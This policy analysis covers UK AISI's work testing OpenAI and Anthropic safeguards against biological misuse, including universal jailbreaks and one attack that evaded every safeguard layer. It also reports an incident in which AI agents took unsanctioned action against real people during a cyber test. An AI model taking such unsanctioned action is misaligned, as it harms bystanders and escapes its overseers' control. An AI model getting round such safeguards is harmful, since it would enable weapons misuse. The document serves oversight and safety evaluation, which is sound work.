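In May 2025, the institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which is the best-documented example of its influence. The work continued as OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, in July, and GPT-5 in August. These were the first models that OpenAI treated as High risk for biology and chemistry, so its decision to release them depended on whether the safeguards were good enough.

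The safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second AI model, which judged whether the answer was safe to show. OpenAI could also ban users who kept asking for dangerous help.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists the access it gave the institute:

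- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- helpful-only versions of the models
- the company's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
- the option to have some protections switched off, so that testers could examine others separately

The testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many harmful requests. They reported each weakness to OpenAI, which changed the system and let them try again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built versions of the system for particular tests.

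Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, government testers completed four rounds of testing and found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions. OpenAI said it had patched all seven. From May to August, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in its product and policy enforcement, trained some classifiers further, and corrected settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering a check.

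In the GPT-5 system card, published in August, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found several ways around the model's own refusals. OpenAI said its monitoring system would have caught most of them, but one had evaded every layer of safeguards and "is being patched". The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually been banned.

That argument is plausible, but the institute could not test it directly because OpenAI had turned off its banning system for the testers. OpenAI checked banning separately for ChatGPT Agent by sending two days of traffic from its testers through the normal review process, and its staff banned every active tester. This shows that the reviewers could recognise heavy, obvious misuse, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a patient attacker who spreads requests over several accounts and many weeks.

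OpenAI's account is also the main source for the institute's verdict. According to the company, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access, but gave no findings and referred readers to the companies' posts.

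### The work with Anthropic and the strength of safeguards

Anthropic gave the American and British institutes similar access. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it provided internal documents about its safeguards, live scores from its classifiers, and models with different levels of protection. Both institutes tested several versions of these classifiers before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

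The two institutes found a range of weaknesses, some after release. Anthropic fixed most of those it described with patches or better detection. One universal jailbreak revealed a more basic problem, and the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. This is a larger change than any Anthropic has publicly attributed to the NNSA's tests. However, Anthropic credits the two institutes together, so outsiders can't tell which institute found which weakness.

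UK AISI's own figures suggest that work of this kind has made the best-defended models harder to misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than seven hours in the second. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

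The improvement was also uneven. Some recent models' safeguards could be bypassed with basic, widely known methods, and protection was usually weaker for subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and the institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort the developer puts into them. The seven-hour figure may also have soon become outdated, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

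The institute cautions that its measure of a jailbreak's success doesn't capture whether the information the model gives is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Readers also need the results of the institute's tests of the same model's abilities to judge that.

For models released in 2026, few such results are public. The institute's list of posts includes reports on the hacking abilities of named models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, but no equivalent for chemistry and biology. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, names UK AISI as one of the bodies OpenAI has worked with on biosecurity but does not report what the institute found.

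The institute's newer work covers specialised biological AI tools. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo the effect. A second study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will offer less protection.

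### What being part of government adds

When the UK government set up the institute, its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. This is close to true for nuclear weapons, but the institute's published work doesn't support it for chemistry and biology. PhD scientists supplied the human scores, the question sets resemble SecureBio's, and Active Site ran its trial of novices without a government laboratory.

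UK AISI's work with OpenAI is better evidence of a distinctive contribution, because UK AISI found an attack on GPT-5 that private testers did not. FAR.AI, a private research group, spent 80 hours on the same model and found no way to get high-quality answers past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI also hired 19 people with biology PhDs, who spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these produced information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitoring would have blocked all three.

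UK AISI had an unfair advantage because it had months to work, could read the monitors' reasoning and didn't have to worry about being banned. A private group with the same advantages might have done as well. OpenAI said that some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find without this access. OpenAI also supplied the specific biological queries that the testers used in the work on ChatGPT Agent, so the institute had little chance in that work to use any secret knowledge it had about which questions matter most.

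Developers describe the benefit more broadly. Anthropic says that governments have deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and that the two institutes helped it see where its threat models needed more evidence. OpenAI praises the institute's knowledge of both AI and biosecurity. Both companies benefit from good relations with governments, so their statements should be discounted somewhat. Still, intelligence would help most with threat modelling. An official who knows why past plots failed could tell a company that it is guarding the wrong step, without explaining how they know.

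The institute's position in government may affect what happens around a test more than the test itself. Public money pays its staff, so it doesn't depend on developers for income as a hired tester does. It can compare products from competing companies and take a worrying result straight to ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. A private tester that found the same problem might have to choose between keeping it confidential and breaking an agreement to tell the press.

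The institute is not fully independent of the companies it tests. It is not a regulator, relies on companies for voluntary access, and has no power over their release decisions. Leung and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, both used to work at OpenAI, and the government wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The institute therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with these companies, though none of this shows that it has softened a finding.

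Government status doesn't guarantee secure testing either. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. The institute has since tightened its security and says more work remains. The incident did not involve biology, but a developer that gives a tester a helpful-only model and the details of its safeguards needs to trust the tester's systems as well as its staff.

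### What the institute withholds

In February 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. It would publish selected findings, subject to limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. In November 2024 it repeated that it could not release everything because its results often contain sensitive material, and it stressed that its tests do not certify that a model is safe.

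In practice, the UK AI Security Institute withholds more about chemistry and biology than about other subjects. Its 2025 research agenda describes how the institute studies hacking, crime and autonomous AI but, according to a footnote, leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results on biology but omits the most dangerous tasks and doesn't name the models behind the scores. The institute shares findings more fully with British officials, the US government and national security partners.

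Some of this secrecy is justified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* points out that publishing more would build trust and let other researchers repeat a study, but could also draw attention to dangerous information. For example, a list of the tasks a model does very well would help someone planning an attack.

However, the rule gives the institute wide discretion. "Sensitive" could cover a laboratory method that might kill people or a result that would embarrass a company. Withholding "proprietary" information protects developers' trade secrets and may be necessary to get access, but the public can't check how often it also protects developers' reputations. The government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" when it founded the institute, but outsiders can't hold the institute to account for results they never see.

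Outside researchers can't easily check the institute's published results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* noted that the institute had so far published performance tests on two models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers many more, but it doesn't name them or include the questions, so another laboratory can't repeat its biology tests to see whether its own experts would also score 38%. Developers can presumably challenge the findings on their own models, but they have much more reason to dispute a result that makes a model look dangerous than one that makes it look safe.

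Private testers have sometimes been more open than the institute. SecureBio, for instance, published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol under the model's name but withheld the dangerous details. This suggests the institute could publish more about named models without revealing much dangerous information.

The institute already assesses models against developers' own risk thresholds, so it could start by publishing whether it agrees with a developer's conclusion that a model falls above or below a threshold. This would not reveal its questions or methods. It would have been particularly useful for Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed just below its threshold for new weapons. The main obstacle is probably that the institute has no legal power to demand models, so a company expecting public disagreement could refuse to hand over its next one.
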